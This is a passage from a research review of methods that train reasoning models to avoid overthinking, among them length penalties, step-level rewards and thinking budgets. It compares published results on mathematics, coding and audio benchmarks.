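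*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cuts each response off at a token limit instead of using a length term, and gives a reward of 1 if the remaining text contains the correct final answer. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the 5,000-token response in the example scores 0, the same as the wrong answer, while the 1,000-token and 3,000-token responses both score 1. Hou and colleagues tighten the limit in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. At each stage they continue from the version of the model that writes the shortest responses, provided it has lost no more than a tenth of its original accuracy on older AIME problems.

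### Hard questions and collapse

A fixed penalty per token lowers rewards most on difficult questions. With γ at 0.0001, a correct response of 12,000 tokens scores −0.2, less than a wrong answer. If it is the only correct response in its group, training makes it less likely and the wrong ones more likely. Responses this long are common. One of the small models that Peng and colleagues trained initially averaged 12,158 tokens on AIME 2025. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) similarly warns that too high a coefficient can push the reward of a long correct answer towards zero.

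Peng and colleagues call this a mismatch between difficulty and penalty. They argue that a fixed penalty is too harsh on hard questions and too lenient on easy ones, but their results support only the first claim. They applied GRPO with a linear penalty to DeepScaleR, a small reasoning model already trained extensively with reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school problems, its responses shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224 and its accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%. Accuracy on the harder AIME 2025 fell less, from 31.1% to 27.5%. Arora and Zanette's calculation may explain why the penalty was not too lenient on the easy problems. Most groups on easy questions are entirely correct, so GRPO's division cancels the coefficient.

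As a remedy, Peng and colleagues multiply the length part of the advantage by the share of the group that is correct. If one response in eight is right, the penalty has an eighth of its full strength. They also tested the method with each part removed. Without the scaling, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5% to 21.9%. When they kept the scaling but compared lengths across the whole group, accuracy was 25.4% on AIME 2025 and slightly higher than with the full method on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. But responses on MATH500 averaged 3,973 tokens instead of 3,248. The scaling seems to have protected accuracy, while the separate comparison mostly shortened responses. This counts somewhat against the claim that dilution punishes long correct answers too severely.

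Feng, Wen and colleagues report a much worse collapse. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters under a uniform penalty, and its accuracy on MATH500 was 96% at the easiest difficulty level and 7% at the hardest. In another example, a solution shrank from 258 tokens to 28 under a uniform penalty, skipped necessary steps and reached the wrong answer. Their penalty formula applies to wrong answers as well as correct ones, so training may have reinforced quick failures on the hardest problems.

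Their method, PACE, limits the penalty's effect in two ways. First, it scales the penalty by 1 − cos(πp/2), where p is again the share of correct responses. The factor is about 0.08 when a quarter of the responses are right, 0.62 when three-quarters are right, and 1 when all are. Second, PACE protects the opening of each response, to keep the penalty from removing early steps on which the rest of the solution depends. At the start of training, the first 512 tokens come from a frozen copy of the original model, and this prefix shrinks to nothing over 100 training steps.

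Removing either protection lowered accuracy on MATH500, from 93.1% to 80.2% without the difficulty scaling and to 90.2% without the prefix. A prefix of 1,024 tokens was hardly better than none, because it often contained the whole solution and the model could read off the answer. Even with the scaling, training can still make a long correct answer less likely. In the example with four responses, PACE's formula gives the 5,000-token response a reward of 0.38, below the group mean of 0.48.

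*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes DiPO, a method that uses another model, DeepSeek-V3, to estimate difficulty. DeepSeek-V3 answers every training question once, and a longer or wrong answer marks the question as harder. DiPO's stated aim is to shorten reasoning on simple questions and preserve it on complex ones, but the printed formula does the opposite. It multiplies the length penalty by a factor that rises from 1.0 for the easiest questions to 2.6 for the hardest. A correct response of 4,500 tokens would score 0.5 on an easy question and −0.3 on the hardest. The printed formula may contain an error. DiPO did save more tokens on easy benchmarks than on hard ones, but so did Arora and Zanette's method, which has no difficulty term.

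Training with DiPO can also still collapse. Accuracy on MATH500 peaked at about 94.5% after 20 training steps, was about 92% at step 60, and dropped sharply right after. Wan and colleagues stopped at step 60, which they chose by watching a benchmark on which they also report results.

The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two similar safeguards. Light-R1 limits the bonus for short correct answers so that length does not collapse early in training, and another method adjusts the coefficient as the model's accuracy changes.

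*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) disputes this diagnosis and attributes the loss of accuracy to poor optimisation rather than crude penalties. It uses the same kind of cut-off as ThinkPrune but, among other changes, normalises rewards over the whole training batch instead of within each group. It reports cutting length by more than 70% while exceeding the accuracy of all earlier baselines. Arora and Zanette's results partly support this view, since they prevented a collapse by leaving out GRPO's division step, without changing the penalty. But a better optimiser can't fix a reward that ranks a long correct answer below a wrong one.

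### Savings and accuracy

Arora and Zanette trained two of the small models that DeepSeek had taught to imitate R1, for only 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems. With α at 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses on MATH500 shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. With α at 0.2, its responses on AIME 2024 shrank from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by two points. The highest setting, 0.4, shortened responses so fast that accuracy fell more. An α of 0.2 reduced token use by 77% on GSM8K and 22% on AIME, compared with the same training without a penalty.

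The table gives results for the later methods. The papers use different training data and token limits, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Method and starting model | MATH500, tokens | MATH500, accuracy | AIME, tokens | AIME, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkPrune, DeepSeek 1.5B | 5,560 → 1,938 | 82.9% → 83.2% | 15,484 → 5,631 (2024) | 29.4% → 27.1% |
| ThinkPrune, QwQ-32B | 4,289 → 2,162 | 95.1% → 93.8% | 13,822 → 7,631 (2024) | 78.8% → 72.5% |
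| Peng and colleagues, DeepSeek 1.5B | 4,662 → 3,248 | 85.0% → 86.2% | 12,158 → 9,616 (2025) | 21.9% → 26.5% |
| Peng and colleagues, DeepScaleR 1.5B | 3,093 → 2,082 | 90.1% → 88.8% | 8,301 → 6,109 (2025) | 31.1% → 29.8% |
| PACE, DeepSeek 7B | 3,832 → 1,490 | 92.8% → 93.1% | 12,977 → 5,849 (2025) | 38.6% → 39.4% |
| DiPO, Qwen3-4B | 3,187 → 1,355 | 87.8% → 92.2% | 7,442 → 5,950 (2025) | 26.7% → 43.3% |

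Most of the methods save a smaller share of tokens on AIME than on easier problems. But PACE saved about 55% on both GSM8K and AIME 2025, which is surprising for a method designed to shorten responses less on hard questions. Hou and colleagues also compared ThinkPrune with a penalty in the style of Kimi k1.5, using the same model and data. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was the same, but ThinkPrune's responses were 15% shorter.

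Several models became more accurate while writing less, but much of the improvement could come from further training rather than from shorter reasoning. When Peng and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model without a length penalty, its average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 65.0% to 68.1%. With their full method, it reached 68.5%. The penalty cut about a fifth of the remaining tokens without losing that gain.

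ThinkPrune's results fit the same explanation. Its average accuracy rose slightly, from 56.8% to 57.4%, for the DeepSeek model, which had only learned to imitate R1's outputs. Accuracy fell for the two models that had already had reinforcement learning, from 65.7% to 63.2% for DeepScaleR and from 85.6% to 82.4% for QwQ-32B, a larger model from Alibaba's Qwen team. The main results in the PACE and DiPO papers compare the trained models with the originals but not with models trained without a penalty, so they can't separate the two effects.

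The large gain for DiPO on AIME has another likely cause. Wan and colleagues capped responses at about 8,000 tokens in every test, and the original model averaged 7,442 tokens on these problems, so many of its responses probably hit the cap before reaching an answer. Prompting the original model to write terse drafts raised accuracy from 27% to 37%, and a prompt with an estimated token budget raised it to 40%. DiPO reached 43%, which is one more correct answer out of 30 than the token-budget prompt.

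### What the reward leaves out

These rewards depend almost entirely on whether the final answer matches a known one and on how many tokens the response used, so Arora and Zanette excluded proofs and other problems without a checkable answer from their training set. Some judgment tasks do have checkable answers. The students in the grade-prediction task had real grades, so a trainer could score each prediction. To score a choice between two contract summaries, someone would first have to decide which is better.

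Even when the correct answer is known, the reward doesn't show why a response failed. For example, three long predictions of a student's grade might all be wrong for different reasons. One contains an arithmetic slip, one gives too much weight to sleep, and one reaches the right grade early and then abandons it. Under the simplest penalised reward, all three score 0. Training then makes every token in them less likely, including the early passage that had the right grade. A length term can't distinguish these cases, though rewards for individual reasoning steps could.

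The correctness reward can still help here. If another attempt stops at the right grade after 1,500 tokens, it scores well, and the model becomes more likely to stop at that point. This would prevent some harmful overthinking, but only by avoiding long reasoning. To repair its long reasoning, the model would have to learn from responses that weigh many considerations over thousands of tokens and still come out right. A length penalty rewards these responses the least of all correct ones, and in the example it makes one of them less likely. On a hard question where only long responses succeed, training does reinforce them, as long as their reward stays above that of a wrong answer. So a length penalty doesn't rule out repair, but it favors brevity much more strongly.

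The trained models also reasoned differently. Relative to their length, ThinkPrune's responses contained far fewer hesitation words such as "wait", slightly fewer self-checking phrases, and slightly more calculation phrases. Feng, Wen and colleagues had a language model label each step of PACE's reasoning on AIME problems. During training, the share of steps that moved the solution forward rose from 61.5% to 72.5%, while the share that verified earlier work fell from 14.0% to 9.8%.

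Both papers conclude that the models mainly dropped redundant checks. The counts are consistent with that, but neither paper removed individual checks to see which ones were catching errors. On judgment tasks, less second-guessing could help a model by bringing in fewer weak considerations, or hurt it by letting it settle on the first plausible one.

Wan and colleagues tested how much redundancy remained after DiPO by also prompting the trained models to be brief. On MATH500, the 8-billion-parameter model's responses shrank by a further 25%, and its accuracy fell from 83.4% to 67.0%. They take this as evidence that the remaining steps were necessary. It also suggests that the responses were already close to the length below which further cuts greatly reduce accuracy.

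### Tests outside mathematics

Brevity learned on mathematics carries over to other subjects. Hou and colleagues tested a ThinkPrune model that had trained only on competition math problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its responses shrank from 10,072 tokens to 4,639 and its accuracy rose from 32.7% to 34.2%. On MMLU, which tests general knowledge across many fields, it used less than half as many tokens and its accuracy fell from 49.1% to 48.3%.

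PACE raised the larger model's accuracy by 0.6 points on a hard subset of GPQA, 1.8 on programming problems and 0.6 on a test of following instructions, while cutting token use by 26% to 33%. DiPO cut token use by 61% on MMLU with almost no change in accuracy. It also raised accuracy on GPQA by almost 8 points, but the 8,000-token cap applied there too, and a prompt with a token budget raised accuracy by nearly 6 points without any training.

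These results are encouraging for anyone who wants cheaper answers, but they provide little evidence about judgment, because the questions mostly test knowledge, derivation or compliance with explicit rules. The questions had no irrelevant facts deliberately added, and the models chose their own response lengths. A model that had learned only to stop sooner could get the same scores. *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization* adds logic problems and reports shorter responses with equal or better performance, but logic problems also require deduction more than judgment.

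*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) comes closer. It applies a length penalty to Flawed Fictions, a task in which the model makes a yes-or-no prediction about a story. The reward falls in proportion to length, by up to half a point, and a response over the maximum length gets no credit. The paper finds that the penalty improved both performance and efficiency over ordinary reinforcement learning on the same task and model, so further training can't explain the difference. However, the model was trained and tested on the same task, so the result doesn't show that the benefit transfers to other tasks. It also doesn't show how accurate the model would be if it had to reason at length, and the paper predicts that the penalty will be harder to balance in long-form writing.

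A few experiments compare models at the same number of tokens, which is one way to tell repair from avoidance. Hou and colleagues stopped the original DeepSeek model and its ThinkPrune version at a series of token limits and made them answer. The ThinkPrune version was more accurate at the same limits, and on MATH500 it matched the original with about half the thinking tokens. Wan and colleagues found a similar advantage for DiPO, which solved more than 80% of the GSM8K problems with a limit of 512 tokens, while the original model solved less than 40%.

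This counts as repair, but only at these short lengths. One of ThinkPrune's examples shows where the advantage comes from. Suzanne walks four miles every third day, and the model has to find the fewest miles she can walk in February. The original model and the trained version both first answer 40. The original uses 453 tokens to restate the problem and 991 to check its first answer, and reaches the 2,000-token limit just as it starts to try a different starting day. The trained version gets through the same stages in about 830 tokens, which leaves it room to try the other starting day and find the correct answer, 36.

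The original model averages more than 5,000 tokens on MATH500 and 15,000 on AIME, so limits of a few thousand usually cut it off before it finishes. Harmful overthinking happens later, after the model has had ample time to answer. ThinkPrune models still write long responses to hard problems, averaging 5,631 tokens on AIME after training with a final limit of 2,000. Hou and colleagues see this as a sign that the models still reason deeply. But a long response isn't necessarily reliable, and accuracy on AIME fell.

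None of these papers tests its trained models on counting with distractors or on grade prediction, or makes them reason for longer than they otherwise would. The decisive comparison, which none of them makes, would require training two versions of one model on the same problems, one with a length penalty and one without. Both would then predict grades at the budgets that Gema and colleagues requested, with a check that their actual responses were similar in length. If the penalised version made smaller errors at the largest budgets, the penalty would have improved its long reasoning. If the two versions were equally wrong at those budgets, the penalty would have taught the model only to stop sooner.

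## Can training penalise bad reasoning steps instead of length?

With a length penalty, the reward still covers the whole response, so training discourages the sound steps in a failed response along with the bad ones. Training could instead give credit or blame to parts of the chain of thought. In principle this could repair long reasoning, because a long response made up of useful steps would lose little for its length. This requires knowing which steps were useful, and human labels for every step are expensive, so two methods from 2026, SWAP and DASH, derive the labels from the known final answer.

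### Measuring what each step adds

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, judge a step by how much it raises the probability of the right answer. Their method, SWAP, divides the reasoning into at most 25 steps of about 350 tokens each. After each step, it computes the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the known answer, given the reasoning so far. (*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) uses a related procedure purely as a measurement, cutting a finished chain at each step and sampling answers.)

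A step's progress reward is the amount by which it raises this log-probability above its highest earlier value, or zero if it doesn't. A model therefore can't earn the same reward twice by lowering the log-probability and raising it again.

SWAP also has a length penalty. For a response of L tokens, the total penalty is

P = λ × (L − M) / M

where M is the median length of the correct responses to the same question and λ sets the strength. Responses no longer than M pay nothing. SWAP then divides P among the steps in proportion to exp(−g/τ), where g is the change in log-probability during the step and τ controls how unequal the shares are. Steps that add little take most of the penalty, and steps that lower the probability take even more.

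In an invented example, a correct response has four steps of 350 tokens, the median is 1,000 tokens, and λ and τ are both 1. The total penalty is 0.4. Before any reasoning, the model gives the right answer a 5% probability.

| Step | Probability of right answer afterwards | Progress reward | Share of penalty | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 6% | 0.18 | 29% | 0.07 |
| Finds the key relation | 60% | 2.30 | 3% | 2.29 |
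| Doubts it and tries another method | 40% | 0 | 52% | −0.21 |
| Returns and finishes | 90% | 0.41 | 15% | 0.34 |

SWAP standardises these rewards across the correct responses in the group. Each token then receives the sum of the rewards for its own step and all later steps, so an early step shares the credit for a discovery it led to. A check earns a reward if it catches an error, because that raises the probability of the right answer, but earns almost nothing if it confirms an answer the model was already sure of.

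However, SWAP uses step rewards only in responses that end correctly, because Li and colleagues wanted to keep noisy step rewards from disrupting training on wrong answers. A response that finds the right answer and then abandons it therefore still gets the same negative advantage at every step. SWAP can discourage a detour from which the model recovers, but it can't single out the steps where overthinking leads to a wrong answer.

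Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model with several versions of the reward. The table gives averages over five sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Length penalty on the whole response, no step rewards | 48.6% | 4,251 |
| Progress rewards, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Progress rewards, penalty spread evenly over steps | 53.4% | 4,676 |
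| SWAP | 53.4% | 3,486 |

Aiming the length penalty at weak steps used a quarter fewer tokens than spreading it evenly, with the same accuracy. The progress rewards seem to matter more for accuracy, since the model gained 4.8 points with them and no length penalty. Some of that gain would probably have come from any reinforcement learning. Still, ordinary GRPO ended training at a similar length, around 5,500 tokens, with relatively low accuracy on validation problems. Higher accuracy at a similar length would suggest that training had repaired the reasoning.

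The evidence is weaker for the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters. It reached 66.8% accuracy with 4,072 tokens when trained with SWAP, and 66.7% with 4,573 tokens when trained with Laser-D, which adjusts a whole-response length reward for difficulty. Step rewards also need to be combined with a final-answer reward. When Li and colleagues used step rewards alone, the small model's accuracy fell to 45.4%, below its starting level.

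### Using the model's intermediate answers

Reasoning models often state an answer and then keep reasoning. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, use these statements as labels that need no extra annotation. Their method, DASH, searches the chain of thought for phrases such as "the answer is", compares each stated answer with the known answer, and splits the chain into segments that each end at a stated answer.

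Suppose the right answer is 15, and a model writes 12, then 15, then 15 again after a check, and finally 18. GRPO would discourage the whole response. DASH treats each part differently:

- The text before the first candidate gets weak positive credit, because the response reached the right answer at some point.
- The segment from 12 to 15 gets full positive credit for correcting a mistake.
- The check that confirms 15 gets less credit, and each further confirmation in a row would get less again, down to a minimum.
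- The segment from 15 to 18 gets a penalty that grows along the segment to as much as three times its starting strength.

DASH also gives such a response a slightly higher overall reward than one that never found the answer. This bonus shrinks as the text after the right answer takes up more of the response. DASH therefore still discourages length, but mainly in the reasoning after the right answer. Unlike SWAP, it acts directly on harmful overthinking.

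Lee and colleagues first looked for signs of bad reasoning that don't depend on length. They sampled 960 responses from a 4-billion-parameter NVIDIA model to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, sorted them into five groups by word count, and compared right and wrong responses within each group. They conclude that wrong responses contain more unproductive self-reflection than right ones, even at equal length.

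This finding rests mostly on one measure, recomputation, which counts numbers that keep recurring in calculations. In the shortest group, wrong responses had 14.6 per 100 words and correct ones had 4.9. The gap disappeared in the longest group. Phrases like "wait" and "let me reconsider", a more direct sign of self-reflection, were about equally frequent in right and wrong responses. The comparison also mixes problems of different difficulty, and harder problems may require more repeated calculation. The finding does show that failing responses differ in ways that length doesn't capture, but not that self-reflection caused the failures.

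Lee and colleagues then trained the model in several ways. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that does not divide by response length or by the group's standard deviation.

| Training | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 55.1% | 60.5% | 46.1% | 55.65% |
| GRPO | 67.3% | 53.3% | 61.8% | 45.4% | 56.95% |
| GRPO with a bonus for short correct answers | 66.5% | 56.6% | 58.5% | 45.9% | 56.88% |
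| GRPO with DASH | 68.0% | 52.6% | 62.1% | 47.2% | 57.48% |
| Dr. GRPO | 66.7% | 53.3% | 62.2% | 50.3% | 58.13% |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 67.6% | 57.4% | 65.3% | 47.5% | 59.45% |

DASH with Dr. GRPO has the best average accuracy, 59.45%, which is 2.5 points above GRPO, but Dr. GRPO without DASH already achieves nearly half of that gain. Adding DASH raises the average by 0.5 points for GRPO and 1.3 for Dr. GRPO. But it lowers Dr. GRPO's accuracy on AIME 2025 by 2.8 points, even though Lee and colleagues found that the model abandoned right answers most often on that test. Their conclusion credits DASH with the best accuracy on AIME 2025, but in their results Dr. GRPO scores highest there without DASH.

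They report no repeated training runs or error bars, so we can't tell how much scores vary between runs. Even without that variation, sampling 32 responses to each of 30 problems leaves a standard error of up to 2.3 points in the difference between two scores. The average gain could therefore be partly luck. Adding DASH to GRPO also raised two other models' scores by 1.5 and 4.1 points, which makes it less likely that the whole effect is noise.

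If the gain is real, it came from better reasoning rather than shorter responses, because the average response was almost exactly as long with DASH as with Dr. GRPO alone. With DASH, the model switched approach 41% less often and flagged contradictions in its own work 13% more often. In one geometry problem, the GRPO model tried eight sets of values and ran out of space. The DASH model identified that its picture of the circles was impossible, found the misunderstanding and solved the problem.

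Other examples look more like avoidance. On two AIME 2025 problems, the original model reached the right answer several times but kept checking until it hit the token limit. The DASH model checked once and stopped. Stopping sooner fixes a real failure, but it doesn't show that the model would keep the right answer if it had to continue. Lee and colleagues didn't test the models at imposed reasoning lengths.

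### Rewarding the reasoning in audio questions

Fan, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs*, varied the length of reasoning after training in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts sound as well as text. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds, the model scored 68.6% when it answered directly and 65.2% when asked to reason first. Its accuracy fell sharply as the reasoning grew longer.

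Their method, CESAR, scores the whole chain of thought, so it doesn't give step-level credit in the strict sense. It rewards features of the reasoning in addition to the correct answer:

total reward = 5 × accuracy + format + consistency + keywords + brevity

The consistency reward counts words that the reasoning shares with the final answer and with the question. The keyword reward is based on phrases that suggest structure or logic, such as "therefore" and "considering the options", and on audio terms such as "pitch". The brevity term, which Fan and colleagues call an overthinking penalty, is 1 − (reasoning length / 256). A correct answer is worth 5 and brevity at most 1, so brevity alone can't make a wrong answer score higher than a long correct one.

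The main baseline is Ke-Omni-R, which started from the same model and used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer and the format. It isn't a perfect control, because its training also included a music dataset that CESAR didn't use. Fan and colleagues then added the parts of CESAR one at a time.

| Training | Direct answer | With reasoning | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 65.2% | −3.4 |
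| Answer and format rewards (Ke-Omni-R) | 74.5% | 74.6% | +0.1 |
| Adding consistency | 74.0% | 75.2% | +1.2 |
| Adding keywords | 74.8% | 76.2% | +1.4 |
| Adding rephrased training questions | 75.0% | 76.5% | +1.5 |
| Adding the overthinking penalty | 73.7% | 77.1% | +3.4 |

To vary reasoning length, the researchers told each model to reason in fewer than a set number of words, from 25 to 250, and plotted accuracy against the number of tokens it used. The untrained model's accuracy collapsed at greater lengths. Ke-Omni-R's accuracy fluctuated but stayed fairly steady, with no clear benefit from longer reasoning. Training with process rewards but no overthinking penalty produced a model whose accuracy climbed to a peak of 76.5%. When the penalty was added, accuracy peaked at 77.1% with about 35 to 40 tokens, then settled slightly lower.

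This is better evidence of repair than any of the length-penalty experiments, because the trained models stayed accurate at lengths where the original failed. But the answer and format rewards had already stopped the collapse, and they account for 9.4 of the 11.9 points gained with reasoning. The process rewards and the rephrased questions together add 1.9 points, and the overthinking penalty adds 0.6.

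Those smaller gains are uncertain. A gain of 0.6 points is six questions out of 1,000, and each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Fan and colleagues report no repeated runs, and they chose each model's best length using the same questions as the final scores. The penalty raises the measured benefit of reasoning over direct answers from 1.5 to 3.4 points, mostly because the direct answers get worse.

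The ablation also doesn't fully separate better reasoning from shorter reasoning. The consistency formula divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the longer text. If a four-word answer appears in full in a reasoning chain, the overlap is 0.2 when the chain has 20 distinct words and 0.05 when it has 80. So even without the overthinking penalty, the reward still favoured shorter chains to some extent.

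The chains are also limited to 250 words, far below the thousands of tokens over which reasoning models lose correct answers. The original audio model's decline may come from its lack of training in this kind of reasoning, whereas the models that Gema and colleagues tested had already been trained extensively in reasoning.

To assess the reasoning itself, Fan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio compare reasoning chains from different models. CESAR's chains won about 64% of comparisons with Ke-Omni-R's, counting a tie as half a win. But the judge was given the correct answers and may have favoured chains that reached them. Words like "therefore" may also make reasoning look more logical than it is.

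One of their examples shows that such phrases don't guarantee sound reasoning. The question was whether a person was laughing or crying. The version without the overthinking penalty noted that the sound resembled laughter, but wrongly answered "crying" because it argued that crying was more urgent and therefore a safer guess. The sentence making that argument began with "given", one of the words that earn the keyword reward. The full CESAR model compared the sound with each option and correctly answered "laughing".

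CESAR's gains carried over to two other audio test sets, where it beat Ke-Omni-R by about two points overall, but it did worse on several groups of questions. On questions that required reasoning about paralinguistic cues, such as tone of voice, CESAR scored 57% and Ke-Omni-R scored 60%. These questions probably depend more on judgment than most of the others.

### Step-level credit on judgment tasks

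Step-level credit could be adapted to judgment tasks that have known answers. Suppose a model predicting a grade writes 7.2, then 6.7, then 5, and the true grade is 7.3. DASH would count all three as wrong. A version that scored distance from the truth would give errors of 0.1, 0.6 and 2.3, and could penalise both revisions that made the prediction worse. If the model had arrived at 5 by dwelling on sleep and exercise, training would discourage that passage.

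The labels would be noisier than in mathematics, where replacing a right answer with a wrong one is always a mistake. A model might sensibly lower its prediction for a student who hardly sleeps but then does well anyway. Over many students these errors should average out, and the model could learn how much sleep matters. That would correct the model's reasoning, though perhaps only about similar students. In the dataset where Gema and colleagues reversed the effect of study within subgroups, applying what was learned from one group to another produced large errors.

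A choice between two contract summaries may have no accepted answer. A trainer could substitute the model's most frequent answer and still apply SWAP's formula, but the formula would then reward steps that made the model more confident in the answer it already tends to give. If the model tends to overrate smooth writing, training would strengthen that bias.

Training could also use a process reward model, a separate model trained to grade individual reasoning steps. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tests these models across many subjects and finds that their risk of error grows with the length of the chain. They would therefore be least reliable on long chains, where overthinking most needs correcting. The paper also finds evidence that the step labels used to train them are unreliable outside a single domain.

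CESAR's consistency and keyword rewards don't require a known answer, so a trainer could apply them to any task. But they measure the form of an argument, so they could reward a well-organised case for the smoother summary that never mentions the termination date.

Building judgment tasks that have an answer by design may be more promising. A trainer could take a good summary, change the termination date, and reward steps that raise the probability of choosing the original. The same approach could work with irrelevant facts, since the trainer who inserted them would know which passages rely on them. Models might learn only to spot planted errors, so the test would have to use natural cases and force the model to reason at length. Results for SWAP and DASH are so far limited to mathematics, and Lee and colleagues say that open-ended tasks would need some other sign that the reasoning had gone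 wrong.

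## Do thinking budgets and effort settings improve answers?

A length penalty trains a model to prefer shorter reasoning. With thinking budgets and effort settings, a user can choose how much the model reasons about each question, such as 500 tokens for one and 5,000 for another, or let the model decide. The benefit depends on whether the user or the model can tell how much thinking a question needs.

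### Training a model to keep to a budget

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained DeepScaleR, the small mathematics model, to write reasoning of a requested length. They added the instruction "Think for N tokens" to every training question, with N drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. For a response of L tokens, the reward is

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − α × |N − L|

with α set to 0.0003. They call the result L1-Exact. A shorter second round of training produced L1-Max, which treats N as a maximum:

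reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × clip(α × (N − L) + 0.5)

Here "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. The table shows the reward each formula gives when the prompt specifies 2,000 tokens, assuming the same α in both.

| Response | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |
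| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | −0.3 | 0 |

L1-Max is a length penalty whose zero point depends on the requested length. L1-Exact is more unusual because it also penalizes responses that are too short. If the prompt asks for 3,600 tokens, a correct answer after 500 tokens receives a reward of only 0.07. To get the full reward, the model must give a correct answer in a 3,600-token response. It could do this by reasoning correctly for the full length, which it would have to practise for its long reasoning to improve. However, it could also settle on an answer early and fill the remaining space with text that doesn't affect the answer.

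Aggarwal and Welleck tested L1 with requested reasoning lengths of 512 to 3,600 tokens. On mathematics, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the length. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than S1, a method that cuts the reasoning off at the limit and appends "Wait" if the model stops too soon. L1-Exact was about one percentage point less accurate than a version of the model trained with the same 4,000-token ceiling but no length instructions, and L1-Max matched that version.

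On mathematics, the model's average response length was within about 3% of the requested length. On science questions, law-school admission questions and general knowledge, it was off by 20% to 40%. Length control learned on mathematics is less precise in other subjects, which include most judgment tasks. The percentages are based on the average length over a whole test set, so responses that are too long can cancel out responses that are too short.

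The method also works as part of a larger training programme. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 steps with the first reward and 100 with the second, using budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. The largest budget matches the largest in Gema and colleagues' tests of inverse scaling.

L1 relies on the model to keep to the requested length. *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) enforces the limit from outside the model and gives the thinking and the answer separate allowances. Thinking usually takes up more than 90% of a response, so a single cap on the whole response often cuts it off before the answer. A program counts the thinking tokens and, if they reach their allowance, inserts the marker that ends the thinking. The model then writes its answer within the second allowance.

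Models perform poorly under a token cap unless they have been trained with one. DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter programming model, solved fewer than 10% of LiveCodeBench problems when its budget was below 4,000 tokens, even with separate budgets for thinking and the answer. Xu and colleagues therefore used GRPO to train it with separate budgets of 1,000 tokens each. The trained model also worked with caps not used in training.

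| Thinking cap | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 37.3% | 17.9% |
| 2,000 tokens | 41.6% | 28.5% |
| 3,000 tokens | 44.1% | 35.4% |
| 4,000 tokens | 47.0% | 41.9% |
| None | 58.4% | 70.6% |
| None, before this training | 58.1% | 71.7% |

Accuracy rose with every increase in the cap but stayed well below what the model achieved with no cap. Without a cap, the trained model wrote 37% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench than before training and was just as accurate. The smaller mathematics model that Xu and colleagues trained fell from 41.0% to 35.0% on AIME 2024 without a cap, although it still beat L1-Max (27.1%) and L1-Exact (24.2%).

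To find out what the training had improved, Xu and colleagues had one version of the mathematics model do the thinking and another write the answer. Both thinking and answering had improved, but answering had improved more, particularly under tight caps. The model had become better at answering from unfinished reasoning, which raises accuracy at short lengths but doesn't make long reasoning more reliable.

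### Letting the model choose

A budget still requires someone to pick a number. In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) trained a model to make a simpler choice itself, between a short answer and a long chain of thought. They first taught it both styles by giving it a long and a short answer to each question, with a different opening marker for each style. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote one of the two markers as its first token, which committed it to that style. The reward was 1 for a correct short answer, 1 − γ for a correct long one, and −1 for a wrong answer.

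The reward implies a rule for when to think. Suppose the short style is right with probability s and the long style with probability l. Their expected rewards are 2s − 1 and (2 − γ) × l − 1, so the short style earns more whenever

s > (1 − γ/2) × l

If γ were 0.5 and the long style were right 80% of the time, the model would earn more reward by answering briefly as long as the short style was right more than 60% of the time. It would give up as many as 20 points of accuracy to save tokens. On questions where long reasoning lowers accuracy, the short style always earns more, so training on them would teach the model to answer them briefly, provided that it could recognise them.

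Ordinary GRPO fails at this because the model chooses between long thinking and a short answer with a single marker token. GRPO divides by response length, so the marker counts for about 1/500 of a 500-token response and 1/10,000 of a 10,000-token one. At those lengths, the long-thinking marker gets a signal 20 times weaker than the short-answer marker, and both signals are small next to those for the rest of the text. Fang and colleagues found that this could make the model collapse into a single style early in training. Their version of GRPO gives the marker a fixed weight of 1/1,000, whatever the response length, and averages the other tokens separately.

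| Test | Questions answered at length | Accuracy, original → Thinkless | Tokens, original → Thinkless |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 13% | 83.5% → 84.2% | 1,919 → 624 |
| Minerva Algebra | 26% | 95.8% → 94.6% | 3,029 → 1,144 |
| MATH500 | 52% | 86.1% → 81.8% | 5,675 → 2,555 |
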